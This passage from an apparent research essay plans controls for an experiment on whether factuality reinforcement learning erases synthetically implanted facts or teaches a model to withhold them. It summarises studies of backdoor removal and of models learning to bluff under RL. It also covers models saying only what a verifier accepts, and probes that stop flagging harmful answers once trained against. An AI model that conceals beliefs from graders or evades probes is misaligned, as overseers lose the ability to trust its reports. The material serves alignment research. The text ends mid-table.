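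One likely reason is length. An answer's divergence adds up over its tokens, so a task with long answers can produce a large total even if the divergence at each token is small. Dividing by the number of tokens would help, but some tasks also leave more room for harmless change than others. For example, a model can set out its attempt at an arithmetic puzzle in many ways, and switching between them needn't affect its other abilities.

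Matching on divergence has this problem in the ferry experiment, because the unrelated training is by definition a different task from the factuality training. The experimenter can limit the problem by making the two tasks as similar as possible in everything except subject, and by measuring both runs' divergence on a third set of prompts that neither has trained on, as well as on their own prompts. Relying on the third set alone would be unwise, because the evidence from *RL's Razor* is about prompts from the task being learned.

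The measurement should exclude questions about the punished implants. If the model stops mentioning the north shore, that change increases the factuality run's measured divergence. The experimenter would then strengthen the control to match, which would erase more implants and make erosion look more important than it is.

The pirate researchers compared runs at an equal loss of capability, measured by maths scores. This method is simple, but the result depends on which capability the experimenter picks. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a range of published model organisms and found that most still did well on MMLU but had become worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Commenters objected that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that there were good reasons for some of these organisms to follow instructions less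 closely. Both sides may have a point, but two runs with the same MMLU score could clearly differ on something else.

A model's capability scores can also change substantially while an implant stays about the same. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes a way to remove backdoors by training a model on another model's answers and then, briefly, on text from the original backdoored model. The second step often restored the capabilities lost in the first without bringing back much of the backdoor.

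Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to match runs by how much capability they lose, because they may not lose any. When Chen, Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU with GRPO, its average score on other tasks rose by 0.2 points. If the factuality run also leaves other abilities intact, every control run from very mild to moderately strong would count as a match. Capability tests are still useful for checking that neither model has broken down.

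### A control that is harsher than the factuality training

The easiest control is to fine-tune the implanted model on a few hundred Alpaca examples, as in the lie-detection experiment. This control has a serious flaw if the factuality training uses GRPO, because Alpaca training makes the model imitate text it would not have written itself, whereas GRPO shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

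Chen, Razin and colleagues measured how much this matters. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The supervised training used answers from a larger Llama model. GRPO taught two of the three tasks better and damaged other abilities far less. Removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference in most runs, and a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group caused about as little forgetting on two of the tasks. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because of its data, which are answers from the model as it currently is. *RL's Razor* reached the same conclusion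 by comparing four training methods on science questions. The two that used the model's current answers kept it closer to its starting point, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers.

Supervised training on answers that the model gave before training began still caused severe forgetting, but most of the forgetting disappeared when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

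Suppose, with invented figures, that Alpaca training lowers retention of the forty implants from 90% to 42%, and the factuality training lowers it to 40%. The experimenter might conclude that erosion explains almost all of the loss. But if unrelated GRPO would have left retention at 85%, something specific to the factuality training caused most of the loss. A control that causes more erosion than the factuality training does will overstate the role of erosion and could hide a strong case of conformity.

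The Ed Sheeran result may have this flaw too. The reader who asked about edited knowledge suggested that part of the drop came from training the model to imitate Alpaca's unfamiliar answers, and that training on the same questions with the model's own answers might do less harm. This test would be easy to run and very useful. The answers would have to come from the model that holds the belief, since training on the original model's answers weakened the behaviour that de la Fuente and Conmy studied.

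There is little direct evidence on how well implants survive unrelated reinforcement learning. SebastianP, one of the pirate researchers, guesses that reinforcement learning would be much worse than supervised training at removing backdoors. This fits Hu and colleagues' results, in which the effects of their documents tended to last better through reinforcement learning. Neither is enough to predict how many SDF facts would survive a few hundred steps of GRPO.

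The control is needed even though reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting. In a simple simulation with overlapping bell curves, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the target moved further from the starting point. Training a model that almost never says "I don't know" to say it half the time may well involve such a distant target.

Supervised training on Alpaca can still serve as a quick first test. If most implants survive it, they would probably survive a gentler run too, so erosion is unlikely to explain a large loss. If they don't, the result is ambiguous and the experimenter needs a better control.

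### Changing the subject and little else

The better control starts from the same implanted model as the factuality training and uses the same algorithm, group size, learning rate and drift penalty. If the factuality training begins with a supervised stage on the model's own best answers, as it did for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the control should too.

The control's answers should also match the factuality run's in format and length. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training on jigsaw puzzles did the most damage to tasks whose output format resembled the puzzles'. If the factuality run trains the model to write three paragraphs about a place and the control trains it to print a single number, the control will probably disturb the ferry answers too little and understate erosion. The lengths should match throughout the run, not just at the start, because factuality training can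 shorten answers considerably.

Word problems with a worked explanation in prose would be a reasonable subject for the control. A program can check the final number, so the reward doesn't depend on any fact about the world. The reward shouldn't give credit for short answers or for "I don't know", since the model could carry either habit over to Tarnholt. The problems also need to be moderately difficult, so that most groups contain both right and wrong answers. Hundreds of steps of training on easy problems would barely change the model.

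Maths may be too distant a subject, though. Training on thousands of questions about towns, people and films probably disturbs stored facts more than training on arithmetic does, even if the divergence is equal. Questions about a passage supplied in the prompt would be closer, but they would teach the model to trust documents over its own memory, which is uncomfortably close to conformity. Using two or three subjects would show how much the choice matters. The experimenter could also keep the factuality questions and change only the reward, for instance by making it random, but this separate control has its own difficulties.

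### Comparing along a curve

No measure of strength is fully reliable, so the result shouldn't depend on a single matched pair of runs. It's safer to train both models at two or three learning rates, save them at many points during training, and record the divergence and the retention rate each time. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that a backdoor sometimes disappeared early in training and came back as the same training continued, so a single measurement could have shown it as either present or gone.

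An invented example shows how to read the results. The divergence here is per token, on prompts that neither run trained on.

| Divergence | Retention after unrelated GRPO | Retention after factuality GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 58% |
| 0.04 | 79% | 40% |
| 0.08 | 68% | Not reached |
| 0.16 | 52% | Not reached |

The factuality run ends at a divergence of 0.04 with 40% of the implants left. At the same divergence, the unrelated run still has 79%, a gap of 39 points. The rest of the column shows how much the gap depends on the matching. If the factuality run was twice as disruptive as its divergence suggests, the fair comparison is with 68%, and the gap is still 28 points. If it was four times as disruptive, the gap shrinks to 12 points, or about five facts out of forty, which could easily be chance. To claim that erosion isn't enough, an experimenter has to argue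 that divergence doesn't understate the disruption by that much. Given the large mismatches between tasks in Chen, Razin and colleagues' results, that argument is believable only if the two tasks are very similar.

If the two columns had been nearly identical, the factuality training would have erased no more implants than unrelated training of the same strength. If the unrelated run had erased most of the implants by 0.01, too few would be left to show any effect of the verifier. The unrelated run needs no verifier or web searches, so it makes sense to do it first and implant the facts again, more firmly, if they don't survive it.

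If factuality training erases clearly more of the implanted facts than maths training does, general forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But the two runs differ in more than whether the training judges the implanted facts. Factuality training also teaches the model to be careful about facts, leave out doubtful details and perhaps abstain, which training on maths word problems doesn't.

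## Rewards that do not mention the fact

Another control keeps the factuality questions and the algorithm but uses a fact-neutral reward, which always gives the same score to two answers that differ only in whether they state the implanted fact. If the model stops saying that the Tarnholt ferry terminal is on the north shore under this reward, the verifier's verdict on that claim can't have caused the change.

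An experimenter can make a reward neutral by deleting the claim before scoring, leaving out the questions that bring it up, assigning scores at random, or reusing scores from another run. Each method also removes something else from the training.

### Deleting the claim before scoring

Claim masking is the smallest change. After the verifier splits an answer into claims, a filter deletes any claim about where the terminal is, and the remaining claims determine the score. The table compares this with other ways to treat the implant, using plain precision (supported claims divided by all claims) and two invented answers. Each answer makes eight claims about other things. All eight are supported in the first answer, but only three in the second.

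| Treatment of the implant | All eight supported: with implant | Without | Three of eight supported: with implant | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit (uninformed verifier) | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | 1.000 | 3/9 ≈ 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Half credit | 8.5/9 ≈ 0.944 | 1.000 | 3.5/9 ≈ 0.389 | 0.375 |
| Full credit (informed verifier) | 9/9 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 | 0.375 |
| Masked | 8/8 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.375 |

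Giving half credit to a claim that the verifier can't check penalizes the fact in an answer whose other claims have a precision above one half, and rewards it if their precision is below one half. In general, adding a claim with credit $c$ raises an answer's precision if $c$ is above that precision and lowers it if $c$ is below. Precision stays the same only if $c$ equals it, which has the same effect as masking the claim.

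The same arithmetic applies to the variant in which Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded their model for the share of its claims that were not contradicted. A claim that no document addresses gets full credit, so mentioning the terminal's move would raise a weak answer's score. Their model exploited this reward by adding correct but less relevant statements. Their main reward, which is all or nothing, avoids the problem if the verifier follows its rule.

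The filter has to delete every claim about the terminal's location, including wrong ones. If it deleted only "the north shore", "the south shore" would still count as unsupported, and the reward would favour the implanted location over others. It also has to recognize paraphrases such as "passengers now board beside the lighthouse", because training will push the model away from any wording the filter misses.

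Other parts of the reward may need changes too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward includes a comparison by a language-model judge, which should see the answer without the sentence about the terminal. It also includes a bonus for the number of supported claims. In a nine-claim answer, a claim about the terminal leaves only eight that can earn the bonus, so the bonus favors answers that use all nine on documented matters. Dropping the bonus from every run being compared solves this.

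### Checking neutrality within each group

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a reward that is neutral on average can still change how often the model states the fact. If typical precision is about 0.5, giving the fact half credit might leave the average score across the training set unchanged while removing the fact from answers about well-documented towns and adding it to answers about obscure ones. Small differences in reward also matter, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a leftover penalty of 0.001 as strong as one of 0.1.

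Two checks can detect these problems. First, the experimenter can remove the sentence that states the fact from sampled answers and check that their scores stay the same. The experimenter can then use the training logs to compare, within each group, the average advantage of answers that state the fact with that of answers that omit it. A difference means that something that tends to accompany the fact is affecting the score.

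Even with masking, training affects the fact's wording because GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage. The words "north shore" become more likely when the rest of the answer scores well and less likely when it scores badly. These changes should roughly cancel out if the fact is unrelated to the quality of the rest of the answer, but they still disturb the model.

### Leaving out the questions

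Masking doesn't work for a direct question about the terminal, because deleting the claim leaves nothing to score. The experimenter could give every answer the same reward, which produces no update, or leave the question out.

The easiest neutral reward to set up leaves out every question about Tarnholt. The experimenter replaces them with the same number of questions about other towns, then searches the sampled answers for stray mentions of the terminal. But this also removes the updates to answers about Tarnholt, and those updates are probably among the most likely to damage the ferry fact, so the run may understate erosion. If a masked run loses many more implants than a run without the questions, updates on nearby claims probably cause the extra losses.

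### The lottery control

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer at all. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a partly random reward, which they call a lottery, to study when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In their main task, a logic puzzle, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. To show that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. On puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, a valid list earned $r$, an invalid list earned nothing, and the bluff of claiming that it did follow always earned $b$.

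Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave a valid list in 77% of its attempts. In one comparison, $b$ was 0.6 and $r$ was 0.737, so an honest attempt received about 0.57 on average, slightly less than the reward for bluffing. The lottery gave any honest attempt a 77% chance of receiving 0.737, whether or not the list was valid, so the two rewards had the same average at the start.

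The checker and the lottery led to opposite results. Honesty fell sharply at first in all four checker runs, but after 160 steps the models gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of test puzzles. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the share of valid lists rose to 86% or 87%, and honest attempts eventually received higher rewards than bluffs, while the lottery gave no extra reward for better lists.

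Bottman and Oblomkov ran nine such pairs, at two difficulty levels, in which bluffing earned more reward at the start. Five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, two collapsed, and two ended in between, while every lottery run collapsed. In two further pairs, honest attempts earned more reward from the start, and the model stayed honest under both rewards.

The lottery and the checked reward started with the same average, so the amount of reward can't explain why only the checked runs recovered. However, the lottery doesn't control for forgetting. In the nine pairs, it rewarded bluffing more than honesty, so it pushed the model to bluff, and measurements inside the collapsed models suggest that they still represented the truth. The two kinds of run also ended with such different behaviour that they probably didn't disturb the model equally. The average rewards matched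 only at first, since the checked runs received more as their lists improved.

A direct copy of this lottery would not be fact-neutral. If answers that state the ferry fact received random rewards averaging 0.889 and the others received 1.0, training would still discourage stating the fact. Even equal averages aren't always enough if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't do this, but they calculated that in their model it would lower the balance point to where honest attempts received, on average, only 77% of the reward for bluffs. Such an algorithm would favour a random reward over a certain one with the same average. To be neutral, the lottery has to give every answer in a group the same chances, whether or not it states the fact.

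Within each group, the control's scores also need the same spread as the real reward's. Suppose the verifier gives every answer about one town 0.9 and every answer about another 0.5. GRPO learns nothing from either group because the scores within it don't differ. If the experimenter instead drew 0.9 or 0.5 at random for each answer, the scores would differ within nearly every group, and the control would disturb the model much more than the real reward. The experimenter can avoid this by running the real verifier and shuffling its scores among the answers in each group, which keeps the group's mean and spread the same.

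### What random rewards can teach

Random rewards can change a model substantially, even though they give every answer an expected advantage of zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with a reward of 1 or 0 decided by a coin toss, and its score on the MATH-500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

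Random rewards strengthened a habit the Qwen model already had. Before this training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others. Afterward, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from clipping, the cap that GRPO puts on the size of each step. Clipping stops rewarding an increase in a word's probability beyond a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a word with a probability of 0.02 reaches the cap at 0.024, while a word at 0.85 never reaches it, because its cap would be 1.02. Likely words therefore have more room to rise. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper but present clipping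 as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

Others have disputed both the explanation and the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Prompting made a large difference in Shao and colleagues' own results, where making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

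Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test that was not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

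Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They derived a limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers more predictable, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also saw gains in Llama and QwQ models, which they take as evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

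These experiments all measured maths, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to implanted facts. But if random rewards strengthen whatever a model is already likely to say, an implanted fact that it states 90% of the time could become more secure, while one it states 30% of the time could vanish. For facts the model usually states, a random-reward control would then understate the erosion that ordinary factuality training causes. Experimenters should therefore use several random seeds and more than one family of models. They can also make only one update per batch of answers, in both the control run and the factuality run, so that clipping never takes effect.

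### Replaying another run's rewards

In real training, scores usually rise and become less varied. Random rewards drawn from a fixed distribution don't reproduce this pattern, but replayed rewards do. The experimenter records the scores from another factuality run, then assigns them in the same order to the new model's answers. If the earlier run used a model without the implanted facts, its scores can't depend on those facts.

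Only the scores should come from the other run. If the experimenter also replayed that run's answers, the implanted model would train on text that never places the terminal on the north shore, which could teach it to omit the fact. It would also lose the protection against forgetting that comes from training on its own current answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed the same stored answers and the same random rewards to two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, starting with identical LoRA weights. Over 16 pairs of 500-update runs, one checkpoint improved more on average than the other and varied more. The difference can't have come from which answers were rewarded. Because identical rewards can still affect two models differently, every run in the ferry experiment has to start from the same implanted model.

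### The informed verifier

The informed verifier provides the opposite comparison. The experimenter can create it by adding one short page to the documents for each question about Tarnholt. The page states only that the terminal moved to the north shore, because a longer page might also support other claims and change the score for reasons unrelated to the fact.

The informed verifier doesn't always reward stating the fact. In the table above, adding the fact to a perfect answer leaves precision at 1.0, while adding it to a weak answer raises precision from 0.375 to 0.444. Direct questions are a clearer test because the right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

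The run with the informed verifier shows whether the implants can survive factuality training at all. If they fade even when the verifier accepts them, they are very fragile. If they survive, they might still have eroded without the reward, because each accepted answer further trains the model to state the fact. Comparing only the informed and uninformed runs would therefore exaggerate the effect of the verifier's rejection, since some of the difference would come from this extra training. Only a run with a neutral reward can show how much.

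### Related claims

The synthetic documents also taught the model about the storm damage, the council vote and the new bus route. If the filter deletes only the terminal's location, an uninformed verifier will still reject these other claims. Suppose an answer contains eight supported claims plus claims about the location, the vote and the bus route. With the location deleted, it scores 8/10 = 0.80, while an answer that avoids the whole subject scores 1.0. This penalty of 0.20 is larger than the original 0.11 for the location alone, so the model could easily learn to avoid the subject even though the reward formally excludes the location.

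The filter should therefore cover every claim that depends on the implant. The description used to write the synthetic documents is a good starting point for listing these claims. But a filter that deletes everything about ferries would remove too much, because the model could then invent timetables without losing reward.

### Caution that spreads

Even a perfect filter leaves the effects of training on other claims. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a useful way to describe them. They study a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, and calculate when those answers become more common relative to right ones. Their basic equation holds for any two groups of answers, so it also applies to answers that state a fact and answers that omit it:

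$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (s_{\text{state}} - s_{\text{omit}})\cdot g$$

Here $z$ is the log-odds of stating the fact, each $s$ is the direction in the weights that would make that group of answers more likely, and $g$ is the direction in which training moves the weights. Masking removes the fact's own contribution to $g$, but the log-odds can still change if the rest of training moves the weights in a direction that favours omission. Moya and colleagues use the term "leakage" for a similar effect, where updates that favour right answers over rejected ones can also favour wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

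Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much an update on one item changes the model's verdict on another. On both their logic and code tasks, updates on one class of items affected the other class almost as much as updates within that class did (ratios of about 0.9 to 1.0). In one run, they trained a model only on programs with bugs and rewarded it for finding the bugs. The model classified 80% of correct programs as correct before training and none of them after 30 steps.

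"I don't know" fits almost any question, so it could spread in the same way. Yue and Vance found that the effect of rejecting correct answers at random barely carried over to new questions, which is more reassuring. But their training also accepted correct answers to the other half of the questions, which may have kept the effect from spreading. Training with a masked fact lacks this safeguard, because the reward doesn't encourage the model to state the fact.

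### Conformity learned from other facts

The model may also learn a more specific rule, to say only what the verifier would accept. It could learn this when the verifier rejects other implants, then apply it to a masked one. The masked fact would then disappear because of conformity, but an experimenter who treated every loss in the masked run as erosion would subtract that conformity from the result.

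Masking all forty implants reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the verifier's sources also lack many true facts that the model learned in pretraining. The model could learn the same rule when the verifier rejects those facts. It can't learn the rule from shuffled scores, which contain no information about what the verifier accepts, but it also can't learn about caution and detail from them.

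These controls are therefore more informative when compared with each other. Suppose the experimenter randomly picks twenty of the forty implants and measures how many the model still states after each kind of training. All the runs start from the same model, which states 90% of the twenty, and we compare them at matched divergence. The figures are invented.

| Reward | Retention of the twenty facts |
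|---|---|
| Uninformed verifier rejects all forty | 40% |
| Twenty masked, other twenty rejected | 60% |
| All forty masked | 75% |
| Scores shuffled within each group | 85% |
| Informed verifier accepts all forty | 95% |

The first two runs differ only in whether the verifier rejects the twenty facts, so that rejection accounts for 20 points. The next gap, 15 points, comes from rejecting the other twenty implants. The model may have learned a rule of obeying the verifier, or damage may have spread from the rejected facts to similar ones. The answers the model gives in place of the implants can help distinguish these explanations.

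The 10-point difference between the fully masked and shuffled runs comes from everything else in the factuality reward, including caution, brevity and any conformity learned from ordinary facts. The effect attributed to the verifier's rejections would be 20 points if the partly masked run were the only control, 35 with the fully masked run and 45 with the shuffled run. The 20-point estimate may leave out conformity that spread from other facts, and the 45-point estimate may include general caution. The 45-point estimate is also too high if random rewards strengthen the implants.

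With twenty facts, a gap of 15 percentage points is only three facts, which could easily be due to chance. The experimenter would need to repeat the runs with different random choices of the twenty before drawing strong conclusions from the gap.

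## Telling an erased fact from a withheld one

Conformity implies that the model still holds the facts it has stopped stating. The reward controls can't test this, because they can only show how much of the loss depends on the verifier's rejections. An experimenter can test it by asking about a fact in other ways, measuring the probability of the answer the model no longer gives, examining the model's internal activity, or seeing how quickly the fact returns with a little retraining.

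### Models whose knowledge is certain

We can learn little from these tests without comparison models already known to have or lack the facts. Kaleem (2026) built such models in *Compared to What?* to check methods for unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to remove 48 of the cities. One comparison model never went through the removal, and another never learned the 48 cities. For a third, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the answers, so the facts had to remain in the frozen layers.

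Kaleem compared the models using AUROC, the chance that a random fact scores higher in one model than a random fact does in another. A value of 0.5 means the test can't tell the models apart. On direct questions, the models that withheld the facts scored 0.52 to 0.55 against the model that never had them, and rewording the questions barely helped (0.51 to 0.58).

For the ferry experiment, the equivalent of Kaleem's never-taught model is an otherwise identical model that learns facts about other invented towns but not the forty under study, then goes through the same factuality training.

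### Asking in other ways

Yue and Vance recovered most of their model's withheld capitals by blocking "I don't know". An experimenter can also use multiple-choice questions, half-finished sentences or a request for a short story set in Tarnholt to look for withheld facts. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rewording the question or including five worked examples in the prompt could raise accuracy on supposedly removed knowledge more than tenfold.

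If the model names the north shore in one of these formats more often than the never-taught twin does, the information is still in the model. The comparison with the twin matters most for multiple-choice questions, because the options include the answer.

The experimenter can also vary whether the prompt suggests grading, for example by saying that a fact-checker will score the answer or that no one will check it. If the model states the fact only when the prompt says no one will check, that is good evidence of conformity, because forgetting shouldn't depend on whether the answer is checked. If the prompt makes no difference, the result is less informative, because training may have taught the model to avoid the claim whether or not the prompt suggests grading.

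Other tasks require the fact without naming it, like Slocum and colleagues' smart-oven task. The model could plan a walk from Tarnholt's station to the evening ferry, or debug a program that prints bus connections. If it sends passengers to the north shore but doesn't say where the terminal is when asked, it is withholding the fact. The experimenter should give the model the same tasks before factuality training, since Apollo Research's models often failed to use facts they could recall.

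### The probability of the missing answer

Even if the model now says "I don't know", the experimenter can prompt it with "The Tarnholt ferry terminal is on the" and measure the probability of each continuation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the taught answer is the north shore, and that a twin model never taught this fact gives it 25% of the total probability it assigns to four plausible sites. If the trained model gives the north shore 45%, some of the implanted fact remains. If it gives 25%, the fact is either gone or no longer affects the answer. If it gives 2%, training has made the answer less likely than it is for a model that never learned the fact, which is hard to explain by erosion alone.

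Kaleem found this last pattern in every model that had gone through removal. The never-taught Qwen3 model gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4, while the models with frozen layers averaged about −70. Some of the drop was general damage, since one removal method, NPO, also lowered the log-probability by 10 to 17 for people no model had learned about. But it lowered the removed answers by a further 8 to 32.

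A selective drop like this is a trace of the fact, because the model's output still distinguishes the right city from the other eleven. However, the model may have kept only a rule against a particular phrase, not a belief about where the terminal is. The drop may also be smaller after GRPO, which stops training against a claim once the sampled answers no longer contain it, so the absence of a drop doesn't rule out conformity.

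### Truth probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. An experimenter can train a truth probe to separate true statements from false ones, then apply it to the implanted fact.

Slocum and colleagues fitted truth probes to layer 35 of their edited 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted an implant as successful when the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false. Facts implanted with SDF scored highly on this test, except for the most implausible ones. Facts merely stated in the prompt also scored highly, even though the model gave them up when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't firmly believe it.

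In a stricter test, the researchers used adversarial probes to look for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed every invented event from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it.

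Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. One probe relied partly on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The Tarnholt move is a recent invented event, so it should look like ordinary knowledge at first. If an adversarial probe can separate the punished facts from the held-out ones after factuality training, the training has marked the punished facts, but the mark could mean either "false" or "don't say this".

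Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a probe could still detect the truth after reinforcement learning had taught models to bluff on logic puzzles. Before this training, they fitted a probe to layer 27 of the model to classify whether each puzzle's conclusion followed, and it was 99% accurate. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to ten models that had almost completely stopped giving the honest answer. Six of the ten had trained under the lottery reward.

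The probe still ranked the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so with the original cutoff it classified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow as puzzles whose conclusion did, the same error the models made when they bluffed. New probes fitted to the trained models were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was 90% accurate, its AUROC in six collapsed models was still 0.90 to 0.95.

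This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change an answer without removing the information behind it. It is weaker evidence about stored facts, because the model works out each puzzle from the prompt. Valid proofs also still earned a higher reward when the conclusion did follow, so training favored preserving the distinction between conclusions that follow and those that don't. When a model is penalized for stating a fact about a ferry terminal, no similar reward helps preserve that fact.

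### Probes that stop working

The shifted cutoff could easily mislead an experimenter who checked only whether the old probe classified a statement as true. It is safer to measure how often the probe scores "the terminal is on the north shore" higher than the same sentence naming a rejected site instead. This comparison still works if every score shifts by the same amount.

Training sometimes changes a probe's whole direction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the average cosine similarity between probe directions before and after GRPO was only 0.44, where 1 means no change, and in one middle layer it was 0.17. But *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a direction that barely changed during DPO training (similarity of at least 0.968), while the related behaviour rose from 58% to 96%. Experimenters therefore have to measure how much a probe's direction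 changes in their own runs.

They can do this by fitting a second probe after training and comparing it with the first. They should train the second probe on ordinary true and false statements, not on the implants it will classify. Otherwise it may learn which implants the experimenter labelled true rather than what the model represents as true.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe gives a single score, whereas the Jacobian lens shows which words a middle layer's activity points towards. For layer $\ell$, the experimenter estimates a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how that layer's activations $h_\ell$ typically affect the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for every word:

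$$z_\ell = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $W$ converts activations into word scores. The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$.

Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to test whether a model silently treats a claim as false. They had trained Qwen3-8B to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They counted how many of the lens's ten highest-scoring words at the end of the tag meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28.

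| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | The fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | False facts taught to other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The trained model showed almost no sign of treating the false facts as false. The result was the same with the original model's lens and with a new lens fitted to each trained model, so it is unlikely to come from training having made the original lens unreliable.

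The lens results only partly matched the models' behaviour. The original model maintained a false fact through two rounds of objections in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model and 55% after an extra stage of reinforcement learning. After that extra stage, the model was less likely to maintain facts with more falsity words through the objections (rank correlation −0.37). There was no such relationship before it.

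That stage rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, and Sutradhar and Roger measured belief the same way. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, since the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Internal measures have the same weakness. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers when it was part of the training signal, although harmful and harmless answers remained separable.

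Factuality training directly targets whether the model states the fact, so questions like those used in training are a poor measure of whether the model retains the fact. Probes and lenses are more trustworthy if the experimenter keeps them out of the reward and doesn't use them to choose training settings.

In the ferry experiment, the lens could show whether "north" appears in the middle layers while the model outputs "I don't know". The word should appear more often than in the never-taught twin, and a general trace of the topic isn't enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a model trained on false baking facts whose activations pointed to words such as "culinary" even on unrelated text. A similar trace of ferries would show that the model had been trained on documents about ferries, but not that it retained the terminal's location.

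### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model that relearns a fact unusually quickly probably retained some of it. But retraining on the fact itself is a crude test, because any model can learn one short sentence quickly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret came back within one to three training steps, while the unedited model took two steps to reach the same level of certainty.

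Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on the others. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

using only the facts left out of the retraining. For information from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%, so most of it had been hidden, not removed. Accuracy still recovered when the removal had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

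The forty implants suit this method if they are independent. The experimenter could retrain on twenty and test the other twenty. The never-taught twin should gain almost nothing on those, because learning about one town doesn't reveal where another town's ferry terminal is.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on text about the same topic as the removed facts sometimes restored nothing even after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored them after a few. So the retraining questions should resemble the test questions, and the experimenter should also retrain the model on new facts in the same format. If that restores the removed facts equally well, the retraining has probably restored a general habit of answering.

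Kaleem also used this method and found that its results could contradict those of the probes. The table gives AUROC against the never-taught Qwen3 model for the models with frozen layers and for two published removal methods, NPO and RMU. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, and RMU disrupts the model's activations when it processes them.

| Test | Facts hidden in frozen layers | NPO | RMU |
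|---|---|---|---|
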